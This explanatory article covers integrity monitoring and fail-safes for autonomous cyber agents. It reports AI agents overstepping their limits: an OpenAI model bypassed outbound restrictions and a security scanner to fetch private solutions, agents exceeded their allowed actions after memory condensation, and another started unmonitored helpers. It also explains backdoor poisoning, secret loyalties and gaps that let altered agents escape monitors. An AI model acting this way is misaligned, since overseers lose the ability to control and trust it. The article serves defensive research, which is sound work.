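# Integrity Monitoring and Fail-Safe Mechanisms for Autonomous Cyber Agents

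## Autonomous cyber agents and the ways operators lose control of them

An autonomous cyber agent is an AI model with tools and memory that plans and carries out operations on computer networks, in attack or defence, with little human direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and is entitled to direct and stop it. Unlike conventional hacking software, which follows steps a programmer wrote in advance, an agent receives a goal and chooses each step based on the results of the last, often unsupervised. Operators value this freedom, but it is also why researchers have proposed two safeguards. Integrity monitoring checks that the agent is unaltered and still doing its task. Fail-safe mechanisms stop the agent, or bring it to a harmless state, when something goes wrong.

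### What an agent consists of

The core of an autonomous cyber agent is a model, usually a large language model. The model is a file of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn incoming text into a reply. A model alone produces only text. The harness, ordinary software, connects it to files, accounts, networks and tools, executes the commands it writes and feeds the results back. Memory stores what the agent has found and what it is supposed to be doing, since a long operation soon produces more text than the model can read at once. Credentials such as passwords and access keys determine which systems the agent can enter. All of this needs computing power, mostly from specialised chips.

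Some designs divide the work among several models. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, expect a military agent to combine separate modules for gathering information, handling network traffic, deceiving people, finding software flaws and writing code, with an "operations module" directing the rest. They consider the operations module the weakest part and describe a reliable version only as a possibility.

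*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the security of such systems, puts the agent's choice at each step into one line:

$$a_t \sim P(a_t \mid H_{t-1}, o_{t-1}; \theta)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $H_{t-1}$ is the history so far, $o_{t-1}$ is the latest observation (such as a web page or a server's reply) and $\theta$ is the weights. The sign $\sim$ means that the system samples the action from a probability distribution, so the same situation can produce different actions. Good behaviour in a test is therefore evidence that the system will behave well next time, but not a guarantee.

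The formula also shows roughly where things can go wrong. Somebody can tamper with the weights or the stored history. Agent integrity means that nobody has changed an agent's code, weights, configuration or memory without authorisation, so it covers both of these but not the observation. In a cyber operation, the observation often comes from machines an opponent owns, and what the agent reads there can make it act wrongly even when all its files are intact.

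### What operators use them for

Penetration testers attack a client's systems, with the client's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Firms such as XBOW and RunSybil use agents for this work. Network defenders can use agents to sort alerts, correlate records from many machines and draft software patches. The White House's March 2026 cyber strategy pledges to adopt such agents for both defence and disruption, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*.

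Spies also use autonomous agents. In 2025, a group that the AI company Anthropic assessed as Chinese and state-sponsored used the company's coding agent to attack roughly thirty targets. People chose the targets, and the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, according to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026). Kurir's *Zašto su AI agenti opasniji od običnih četbotova*, a Serbian news article, cites a November 2026 Reuters report that a group linked to Kazakhstan used an open-source agent framework to take more than 2,000 documents from Tajik state institutions.

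Tools made for one of these trades are easily used in another. According to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, an FBI alert of 13 November 2026 concerned hackers who were automating intrusions with an open-source penetration-testing framework. An agent's stated purpose is therefore a poor guide to the harm it could do if its operator lost control of it.

### The 2026 threat model and its forecast

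In March 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, the report by Kraprayoon, Ee, Rosen and colleagues that set out the two safeguards for agents of this kind. The report covers systems more capable than those just described. It uses the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" for a system that conducts an entire multi-stage campaign without meaningful human direction, about as well as a leading criminal hacking group.

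They set the threshold at the middle step of a five-step scale from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. That step covers the work of about ten experienced hackers over several months, with up to $1 million to spend. Their example of what actors at that level can do is the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company. In their article for Just Security they put the threshold higher, at roughly "tens" of hackers and "at least" a million dollars, so it is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

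The researchers estimated an arrival date by extrapolating from the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes on software tasks, and horizons were doubling about every seven months. The researchers set the threshold at one month of human work, or about 192 hours. Reaching it would take $\log_2(192/6.57) \approx 4.9$ doublings, which gave a date in the last quarter of 2028. On hacking tasks, the UK AI Security Institute's figures started lower, at 1 hour 20 minutes, and doubled about every eight months. At that rate, models would reach the threshold after 7.2 doublings, in the second quarter of 2030.

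Both dates depend heavily on the doubling times. With 4.9 doublings to go, each month added to or cut from the doubling time would delay or advance the software date by about five months. The horizon has grown since then. *Топ-5 киберугроз*, an article in the Russian magazine Эксперт, reports that by a later METR count the best agents complete about half of the programming tasks that would take a person a day and a half. The researchers had called their dates a "suggestive sketch", and the reasons for caution still hold. GPT-5.2's horizon fell to 55 minutes when the required success rate rose to 80 per cent, and a real intrusion often allows only one try. The benchmarks also leave out some skills that a long campaign needs, such as staying hidden for months.

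To reduce the risk of losing control of such a system, they proposed integrity monitoring by software aboard the agent, possibly a second agent, and fail-safe mechanisms, such as a stop that only the deployer can trigger or an automatic self-destruct sequence. They described many of the underlying techniques as immature or untested and asked governments to fund the research. In their article for Just Security, they acknowledged that these safeguards are security measures, which such agents are built to defeat.

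### Three pathways to loss of control

An operator has lost control of an agent when they can no longer reliably direct, change or stop it. The institute's researchers describe three ways this can happen.

In misalignment, the agent pursues something other than what its operator intended, because of a design flaw or unplanned emergent behaviour. For example, an agent ordered to disrupt a foreign military network might spread into civilian systems and shut down hospitals. Agents can also overstep in less dramatic ways. In the experiments of *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents worked on legitimate, solvable tasks while software condensed their earlier context to save space. When the condensed version left out the limits on what they were allowed to do, and an unsafe action was also available, the agents went past those limits. Neither condition produced substantial violations without the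 other. Restoring the original limits removed the failures across several models and kinds of work. This result is encouraging for cases where limits are lost by accident, but less so for an agent that has its instructions in full view and pursues another aim anyway.

In the pathway that the researchers call adversarial exploitation, an outsider manipulates the agent's inputs, communications or memory. Il Foglio reports that in May 2026 an attacker took about $175,000 through Bankr, an assistant that carries out cryptocurrency transactions on command. A cyber agent is more exposed than most software because it constantly reads material on other people's machines. The damage can also be much worse than the objectionable text that a manipulated chatbot produces. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that whoever hijacks an agent with command-line access can take over computers and cloud accounts.

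Operators can also lose control when many agents interact, even if each one works as designed. Small errors and feedback loops build on each other faster than people can respond. The researchers imagine several agents that target overlapping networks and bring down allied systems without anyone intending it. Real cases will seldom fit only one category of failure. AND Magazine recounts that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. That attack involved both unauthorised coordination and aims that no human had set.

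The evidence for these pathways was uneven when the researchers wrote. They noted that experts disagreed about how likely misalignment was to arise on its own during training, but that experiments had already shown adversaries could make AI systems behave harmfully.

### Sabotage, subversion, and damage done by an agent

An adversary who gains access to the agent itself can sabotage or subvert it, a distinction Banerjee and Aarne (2026) make in *AI Integrity*. Sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less able to act independently or wasteful of computing power. Subversion plants behaviour that serves the attacker. For example, a sabotaged agent guarding a company's network would miss intrusions of all kinds, while a subverted one might catch nearly all of them but overlook one particular intruder.

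The difference matters for monitoring. Benchmarks and routine performance checks stand a fair chance of revealing sabotage, because the loss of ability is the whole point of the attack. Subversion can leave the scores untouched. Banerjee and Aarne arrange it in degrees:

- Systematic bias, for instance towards a government's political line, shows up fairly readily in standard evaluations.
- A backdoor is harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger phrase appears. The attack is already feasible: Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.
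- A secret loyalty needs no trigger. The model works towards the attacker's goals across many situations and hides that it does so. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the abilities for this but might soon acquire them.

They focus on the model, but an agent has other parts that can be attacked. Someone who can rewrite its memory or configuration may be able to turn it against its operators without changing the model's weights.

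Sabotage by an agent is a separate case, because the agent itself does the damage. Kurir describes an example in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project during a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026. Writers on the subject use these terms loosely. The institute's report at one point lists "sabotage" as a cause of lost control, but its detailed account lists adversarial exploitation instead, and the Just Security article uses "subvert" for much the same thing.

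### Degrees of loss of control

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreement on how bad a loss of control is. Some definitions require that there be no clear path to regaining control, which would exclude an agent that its operator recovers after a day. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. The team, from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and placed them on scales of severity (how many people suffer and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). They distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

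| Degree | Harm | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event | Relatively easy |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal, such as human extinction | None; the outcome is permanent |

Stix and colleagues warn that the boundaries are inexact, and the middle band is wide, running from a national emergency to nearly the end of the world. The scheme also grades events by their consequences rather than by whether the operator is in charge. In February 2026, according to Il Foglio, an agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, who heads alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, and the orders she sent from her phone did not stop it. She had lost control in the ordinary sense, but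 on this scale the episode would count as a deviation. The institute's report follows the Apollo terms and reserves "loss of control" for events above that level.

### Connected and disconnected agents

Yue ran to her computer and shut the process down by hand, which she could do because the agent was running on a machine within her reach. An operator in that position can record every command, read the agent's memory, withdraw its credentials, cut its network connection and, as a last resort, switch off the power. A company that hosts the model for others has similar powers, and Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign, which ran on its own product. Operators with these powers may still fail to use them in time. Il Foglio cites a report by the firm Kiteworks in which 60 per cent of organisations did not know how to stop a misbehaving agent quickly.

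An operator who wants stealth and deniability has good reason to send an agent into a foreign network without regular contact, because any message home could help the defenders notice the intrusion or trace it to its sender. Without that contact, nobody can approve the agent's actions or read its logs as they accumulate, and a stop command may not arrive. The agent has to carry its safeguards onto other people's machines, where an opponent may capture and study them. The institute's researchers conclude that most of the usual supervision is impossible after release, so operators must rely mainly on onboard monitoring, fail-safe mechanisms and any testing done beforehand.

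For now, model size limits how independently of its operator an agent can run. The weights of a leading open model take up about 150 to 800 gigabytes, roughly 100,000 times the size of a large piece of conventional malware, and the researchers estimated that the first highly autonomous agents would need tens to hundreds of high-end chips. An "agentic implant" is an intermediate arrangement, in which a small model or piece of harness on a compromised machine makes tactical decisions locally. Google's threat analysts have seen early versions, according to Just Security. Dubber and Lazar think size offers weak protection, because thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large companies without timely detection, and an operator could spread a model's weights over many machines. They concede that slow and unreliable links would hamper an agent distributed this way, but regard this as an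 engineering problem that a well-resourced state could solve within a few years. This is a forecast, and they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military agent. If such an agent began to copy itself, stopping one copy would leave the others running.

An agent can also go from connected to disconnected operation without its operator's consent. The institute's report describes a fictional 2029 scenario in which a prototype escapes its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, during testing and is found months later attacking cloud companies in several countries. Its developers would no longer be able to monitor or stop it with the logs, network controls and power switch in their laboratory.

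## Checking that an agent has not been altered

The simplest form of integrity monitoring compares an agent with a record of the version its operator approved. The techniques come from ordinary computer security, where engineers already use them on operating systems and network equipment. They work well for the parts of an agent that stay the same from day to day, such as its weights, but much less well for its memory.

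### What counts as an unauthorised change

Each part of an agent has its own legitimate reasons to change, so what counts as tampering differs from part to part.

| Part | Example of an unauthorised change | When it changes legitimately |
|---|---|---|
| Code (the harness) | Someone removes a check on the commands the agent may run | With each software release |
| Weights | Someone replaces the model with a poisoned one | With each new model version |
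| Configuration | Someone edits the standing instructions or the list of permitted targets | When the operator sets a new task |
| Tools | A supplier's compromised update adds a hidden function | Whenever a supplier issues an update |
| Memory | Someone inserts a false record of what the operator ordered | At nearly every step |

Crude damage to the weights is fairly easy to spot. Banerjee and Aarne note that weights set to zero are visible, and that random noise makes the model's error jump compared with developers' checkpoints (saved copies of the model). They worry more about an attacker replacing the real model with a poisoned one trained elsewhere. Attackers can also combine changes to several parts of an agent. For example, they could alter the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads first, to include a phrase that triggers a backdoor in the weights.

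The changes also differ in how long they last. According to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), hostile text in a prompt affects one session, while a change to writable memory persists and can redirect the agent's goals or leave a backdoor. A compromised supplier can repeatedly alter the agent through updates.

Deciding who may authorise a change is harder when several companies supply parts of an agent. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that run on one company's servers, use a second company's model and call tools from several others. The operator of such an agent needs a trustworthy record from each supplier and has to decide whose updates to accept.

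### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function computes a short, fixed-length value from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same value. An operator can hash the agent's weights on the day of approval, store the result, and hash the file again later. If the values match, the file is for all practical purposes identical to the approved one.

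This comparison is worthless if an intruder can replace the stored value along with the file. Digital signatures address this problem. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who changes the weights would need the private key to sign the new version, so the developer has to guard a small key instead of every copy of a huge file. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints and verifying them at each stage of development. They also recommend requiring several people to authorise each deployment, which makes it harder for one insider to approve a bad version.

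A valid signature shows only that someone approved a version at some point. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so operators also need a list of the versions currently approved for use.

Hash and signature operations on small pieces of data take very little time. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across several organisations, uses hashes and signatures to check every request an agent makes. On a laptop, all the checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds, or roughly 0.02 per cent of the time taken by a one-second model call. This figure comes from a single benchmark run and does not cover heavy traffic.

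### Measured boot

A matching hash is reliable only if the computer that calculates it is, because an intruder who controls the operating system can make the computer report the right value whatever is on the disk. Measured boot addresses this by recording hashes from the moment the machine starts. *RFC 9683* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) sets out the procedure for routers and other network equipment. Each piece of start-up software hashes the next piece before launching it. It then passes the hash, called a measurement, to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip.

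The chip stores measurements in registers that are designed to accumulate values. The firmware company 3mdeb (2020) describes the operation, called an extension, as joining the old register value to the new measurement and hashing the result:

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $m$ is the new measurement and $\|$ means that one value is written after the other.

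Suppose an agent's server starts in three stages, with measurements $m_1$ for the loader, $m_2$ for the operating system and $m_3$ for the harness. The register moves from its starting value $r_0$ to $r_1 = H(r_0 \,\|\, m_1)$, then to $r_2 = H(r_1 \,\|\, m_2)$ and $r_3 = H(r_2 \,\|\, m_3)$. If someone has altered the operating system, $m_2$ is different, and so are $r_2$ and $r_3$. The altered operating system could submit a false value for the harness, but the loader has already recorded the alteration. As Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*, later software cannot remove a measurement because the hash works in only one direction.

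A register may combine thousands of measurements into one number, so the machine also keeps a log of them. An outside checker recomputes the chain from the log and compares the result with the register. The comparison also reveals whether anyone has cut the log short. The log in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* lacks this protection because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Its test detected altered entries but not entries deleted from the end.

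In measured boot, nothing measures the code that takes the first measurement, and Fedorkow and colleagues warn that a fault in that code calls the whole chain of measurements into question. Measured boot also only records measurements, so a machine with altered software will still start. The alteration triggers no response until someone reads the register and acts on it.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets someone check a machine's condition from elsewhere. *RFC 9334* (2023), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a general architecture for it with three main roles. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the document as guidance rather than as a standard. The attester is the machine that must provide evidence of its condition, in this case the server that runs the agent. The verifier judges that evidence. The relying party decides whether to trust the attester,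 and for a cyber agent it could be the service that issues the agent's passwords and access keys.

One common sequence runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends the server an unpredictable number, called a nonce.
2. The server's security hardware signs the nonce together with its register values, and the server returns this evidence with the log.
3. The verifier checks the signature, using the manufacturer's statement that the signing key belongs to genuine hardware. The nonce shows that the signature is new and that nobody is replaying an old one.
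4. The verifier recomputes the log and compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of approved software.
5. The relying party receives the result and decides whether to release the credentials.

The architecture allows the result to reach the relying party in two ways. In the "passport" arrangement, the server gets a result from the verifier and presents it wherever it needs access. In the "background check" arrangement, the server gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport suits an agent that cannot be checked again for every request, but a result becomes less informative as it ages.

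Attestation can also control whether an agent can run. In one use case from Birkholz and colleagues, a manufacturer ships a machine-learning model in encrypted form and releases the key only after the device passes attestation. A server with altered software could not decrypt the model's weights.

They also require the part of the machine that collects and signs the evidence to be isolated from the part it measures. Otherwise, tampered software could produce false evidence that it has not been altered.

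### Attesting AI models and agents

Applying this to AI usually involves a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how a remote verifier can use one to get cryptographic proof that an agent is running specific, unmodified code. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that the technology is already common, for example in phones that store fingerprint data.

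A large model runs mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so protecting the central processor is not enough. Bodea and colleagues found that the protected virtual machines offered by cloud companies left GPU memory exposed to the host's software. Their system, Omega, adds GPUs with similar protection. It also measures the agent's code, model, prompts, tools and any adapters (small add-on files of weights), and combines the results into one identity. A verifier can then distinguish a change of prompt or adapter from a change of model.

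Bodea and colleagues found that a protected virtual machine for a single agent took about 18 seconds to start, and that measuring the agent, its model and its GPU for every action added considerable delay. Such delays matter little for a server that runs for weeks, but they matter more where software creates new agents on demand. Omega therefore reuses the platform's measurements and takes new ones only for the parts that change.

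*EnclaveX* (2026), another design that covers both processors and GPUs, completed an attestation in about 1.18 seconds, little more than 1 per cent longer than the hardware's built-in procedure alone. The test used a minimal application, so it is a poor guide to how long measuring a large model would take.

### The gap between check and use

Size makes weights slow to recheck. Hashing one terabyte at 10 gigabytes a second takes

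$$\frac{1{,}000\ \text{GB}}{10\ \text{GB/s}} = 100\ \text{s}$$

Even if the operator starts each pass as soon as the last one ends, the check reads each byte only once every 100 seconds. If someone changes a byte just after the check reads it, the check will not read that byte again for 100 seconds, and the operator will not see the wrong hash until that pass ends, up to 100 seconds later. Detection can therefore take up to 200 seconds, long enough for an agent that acts every five seconds to take 40 steps.

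Constant hashing would also compete with the model for the machine's memory. Checking once an hour takes up only 2.8 per cent of the time, but a change would go unnoticed for about half an hour on average and slightly more than an hour at worst. Hashing each block of weights separately would help somewhat, because the check would detect an altered block as soon as it reached it, but a full pass would take just as long. An agent's actions are quicker to check than its weights. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, checked agents' actions on a scientific computing cluster once a second and detected all four kinds of attack in their tests, with a median delay of under a second.

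Faster hardware would narrow the gap but not close it because, as Birkholz and colleagues note, an attester's condition can always change immediately after it produces its evidence. Measured boot is even more limited. Fedorkow and colleagues describe its purpose as showing that software was "authentic and unmodified when the device started", and they leave continuous checking of a running system out of scope. An operator can also check the wrong copy, because a hash of the file on disk does not cover the copy in GPU memory that the model is using.

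Preventing changes after the check is usually better than repeating the check more often. If isolated memory prevents anyone from changing the weights after the server loads them, one measurement can remain valid for the whole run. The operator then depends on the isolation. Attestation can confirm that the isolation is switched on, but it cannot prove that the isolation has no flaws.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodic checks of deployed models, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They consider checks during training much harder, because the weights change constantly and there is no stable hash to compare them with. An agent that kept updating its own weights after deployment would be hard to check for the same reason.

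### Backdoors older than the signature

If an attacker plants a backdoor during training, the developer unknowingly signs the poisoned weights. Every later hash then matches, and the agent passes attestation with the backdoor intact.

Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main route for such attacks. They cite the real-world example of a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator", who placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text planted a weakness that let users bypass the model's safety limits. Pliny worked alone, and Banerjee and Aarne expect that a government or an insider could do much more.

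Filtering out poisoned training data is difficult because a backdoor needs so little of it. In experiments that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 documents were enough. These came to about 287,000 tokens, the words or pieces of words on which a model trains. If a filter removed 99.9 per cent of the poison, an attacker would have to supply $287{,}000 / 0.001 = 287$ million tokens for that many to get through. That is about 0.00029 per cent of a hypothetical 100-trillion-token training set for a model with 5 trillion parameters, so even a filter this accurate might not be enough. The calculation assumes that the amount of poison needed does not grow with the model, although the hypothetical model is several hundred times larger than any in the experiments. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to pick out the poisoned examples even when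 researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

Inspecting the finished model can catch some of what hashing misses, depending on how much access the inspectors have. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed. An operator who rents a model over the internet can normally only query it too.

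The same problem applies to secret loyalties, which would pass a hash check if they were in the weights when the developer signed them. Banerjee and Aarne doubted that current models could hold one, but *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, reports working examples in open-weight models, and these escape audits based on questioning alone. The two sources disagree partly because they define the term differently. The position paper counts any model that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosure, whereas Banerjee and Aarne mean a model that plans, adapts and hides what it is doing.

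Signatures become useful again once somebody finds the backdoor, because they let the operator identify every agent that runs the affected version. Signed records of each checkpoint and its training data can also help investigators work out when the model was poisoned.

### Memory that has to change

During a long operation, an agent updates its memory at nearly every step with what it has found and done. Each update changes the memory's hash, so there is no approved value to compare the hash with.

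Current agents often leave this store unprotected. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked in agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found 65 missing. Most of these were protections, such as an audit trail that the audited program cannot alter. In its tests, three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) all accepted a forged record as a message from the user when resuming a saved session. The experiments tested whether a protection existed and do not show how often a real attack would succeed.

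Cryptography can reveal tampering by an intruder who writes to the store directly. The harness can sign each entry when it saves it and link the entries into a chain, as a TPM links measurements. Forging or removing an entry would then break the chain, as long as the intruder cannot reach the signing key or the chain's latest value.

It is much harder to protect the store from false information that the agent itself saves. Suppose an agent is testing a client's network and reads a false claim, planted in a note, that another company's server belongs to the client. The agent saves the claim and the harness signs it, so all the signatures are valid when the agent attacks the server a week later.

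Recording the provenance of each memory entry, or where it came from, would help here. The harness could refuse to treat text from an outside machine as permission for anything, and the operator could delete everything that came from a source later found to be hostile. Omega keeps a tamper-evident log that links each output to the agent's identity, input, context and policy. However, provenance labels become less useful as the agent combines information. A summary of twenty notes, for example, has twenty origins. Marking the whole summary as doubtful because of one doubtful note would soon leave the agent with little usable memory, but leaving it unmarked would hide the origin of any false claim taken from that note.

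Authorised changes can also do damage. In *The Missing Boundary*, the software dropped the limits on what agents could do when it condensed their memory. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping such limits in the signed configuration instead of relying on the agent's memory, so that the harness can restore them.

### Hardware the adversary owns

Even in a friendly data centre, attestation requires trusting several outsiders. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) names the firmware that enforces isolation, the service that verifies the evidence, and the processor's manufacturer, which has to protect the attestation keys. An agent running on an opponent's machine has a more basic problem, because the opponent can take the hardware apart.

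Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who possesses a device can attack it in a number of ways, so an organisation may want to trust only machines on its own premises. An adversary who extracted a signing key could produce valid evidence for any software. Specialised chips can offer varying degrees of protection against being opened or having their power supply disturbed. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks from the threats Omega is meant to withstand.

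A covert agent in a foreign network would be hard to check even without such an attack. The compromised machine may have no suitable security chip, and the operator is unlikely to have reference values for its software. The evidence also has to reach the verifier, but a covert agent avoids sending messages to its operator. The operator learns little from a missing report, because the cause could be tampering, a broken connection or deliberate silence.

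The agent could check itself against a stored reference hash, but whoever controls the machine can change the hash or the code that makes the comparison. Fedorkow and colleagues describe a "Lying Endpoint" problem in network equipment, where malicious software also stops the device from reporting that it is compromised. Self-checks can still catch accidental damage and perhaps tampering by an intruder with limited access, but they are weak evidence that someone who controls the machine has not altered the agent.

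Operators can avoid part of the problem by keeping the weights on their own servers, where they can attest the model, and sending only a small implant into the foreign network. The implant remains exposed to tampering, so they should treat its reports with the same suspicion as any other text from an opponent's machine. This arrangement also requires regular contact with the implant, which a covert operator wants to avoid.

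### The same agent can still behave badly

Integrity checks show that an agent is the same as an approved original. This is valuable mainly because months of evaluating a model are of little help if the operator cannot tell whether that model is the one in use. Attestation confirms that it is, but the agent still has any fault that the tests missed. Bodea and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They assume that a component behaves in line with its measurement once Omega has validated it, and they do not defend against its later compromise.

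An agent that was sound when its operator approved it can also go wrong without being altered. Li, Niu and colleagues use the term "hijacked authorized agent" for an agent that holds its user's valid credentials but has been redirected by hostile instructions in a data file, a shared folder or a tool's output. The computer permits the agent's actions because the credentials are valid, and the encrypted traffic to the model's provider looks normal. Hashes of the code and weights would still match, because neither has changed.

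One proposed check, called "behavioral attestation", compares what the agent does with a profile of the files, network addresses and tools that its task requires. Despite its name, it tests whether the agent's conduct is permitted rather than whether its software has been altered, so it can raise an alarm about an agent that nobody has tampered with.

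## Detecting that an agent has departed from its task

Because hostile text can redirect an agent whose files are intact, an operator has to watch what the agent does as well as check its software. An agent can also depart from its task when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that the company had told to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub. The model followed those instead, got past restrictions meant to block outside access, and published its work. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs.

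METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that these agents could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any person knowing, and might have had a motive to do so. This does not mean that any of them did.

A monitor is a program, model or person that observes an agent and can raise an alarm or trigger a stop. It needs a description of the task, because many of a cyber agent's actions are right in one job and wrong in another. A penetration-testing agent scans servers and tries passwords with the client's permission, so it would constantly set off an ordinary intrusion alarm. Dehghantanha proposes measuring an agent's rate of unsafe actions separately from its rate of out-of-role actions. For example, reading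 a client's payroll records may damage nothing, but it is outside the role of an agent assigned to test a web server.

### What a monitor can observe

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Which commands the agent ran, and against which targets | The purpose of a command |
| Network traffic | Contact with machines outside the permitted list; large outgoing transfers | The content of encrypted messages; harm done inside permitted systems |
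| Use of credentials | Logins in unexpected places; requests for wider access | Misuse of access that the task really needs |
| Computing power | Extra copies of the agent; unplanned workloads | Harmful actions that need little computation |
| Written reasoning | The aim of an action, sometimes before it happens | Aims that the model does not write down |
| Internal activations | Patterns that accompanied misbehaviour in earlier examples | Kinds of misbehaviour absent from those examples |
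| Results on test tasks | Lost skills and known faults | Behaviour that appears only in real work |

The first four signals come from ordinary logs, and they are more useful together. If the network log contains a connection that matches no tool call, either the harness's log is incomplete or something is running outside the harness. Computing power use is a crude signal, but it can expose activity that other logs leave out, such as an agent that has started helpers nobody is monitoring. Anthropic learned of one such group only because a helper deleted many jobs.

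Many models work through a problem in writing before they act, and this text, called the chain of thought, can clarify an ambiguous action. When OpenAI's internal model worked around a security scanner, for example, it wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. However, operators who rent a model may not get the original text. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent blog post about the company's report, notes that Anthropic summarises its models' thinking by default to make the models harder to copy. An operator who monitors the summary could miss incriminating details that it omits.

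Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes each token. A simple detector takes a weighted sum of them:

$$s_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are values learned from labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The calculation takes little enough compute to run on every token, but only someone who runs the model's weights can do it. A high score is also hard to interpret alone, since it shows a resemblance to past examples but not what the agent is doing.

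Periodic test tasks are best at detecting a general loss of ability. Suppose an agent normally solves 90 per cent of a set of 50 tasks, or 45 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2. If sabotage cuts its success rate to 70 per cent, it will solve about 35, a drop too large to be due to chance. Test tasks are much less likely to catch a backdoor that only one task in 1,000 would trigger. Fifty random tasks have a 5 per cent chance of including a trigger, and the operator would need about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

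### Single actions and sequences

Many safeguards examine one action at a time, blocking forbidden commands and asking a person to approve sensitive ones. They can miss a problem that only appears across several actions, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. In one task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked its first attempt, but the model then got past it through steps that each looked acceptable, even though nobody would have approved the result.

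A sequence of steps can reveal a departure that single steps do not, because weak evidence accumulates. Suppose an agent that has departed from its task is twice as likely to take each of ten steps as an agent doing its job. One such step would hardly justify an alarm. If the steps are independent, the departed agent is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely to take all ten. Steps in a real operation depend on each other, so the true figure would be lower, but a check on single actions still misses the accumulated evidence.

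Network defenders have made a similar shift. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts classical monitoring, which applies fixed rules and thresholds to chosen data streams, with monitoring by agents that keep context across events. When something looks odd, these agents can fetch more logs or look at related users and machines.

OpenAI paused internal access to its model and built a monitor that reviews the agent's trajectory, meaning everything the agent has done so far in a session. The monitor checks for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, and it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then examines the record and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, and made long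 sessions easier for users to inspect.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention. This is encouraging evidence from real use, but OpenAI published no detection rate, and the test favoured the new safeguards because it used situations that had already prompted the redesign. The replays also did not always reproduce the original misbehaviour.

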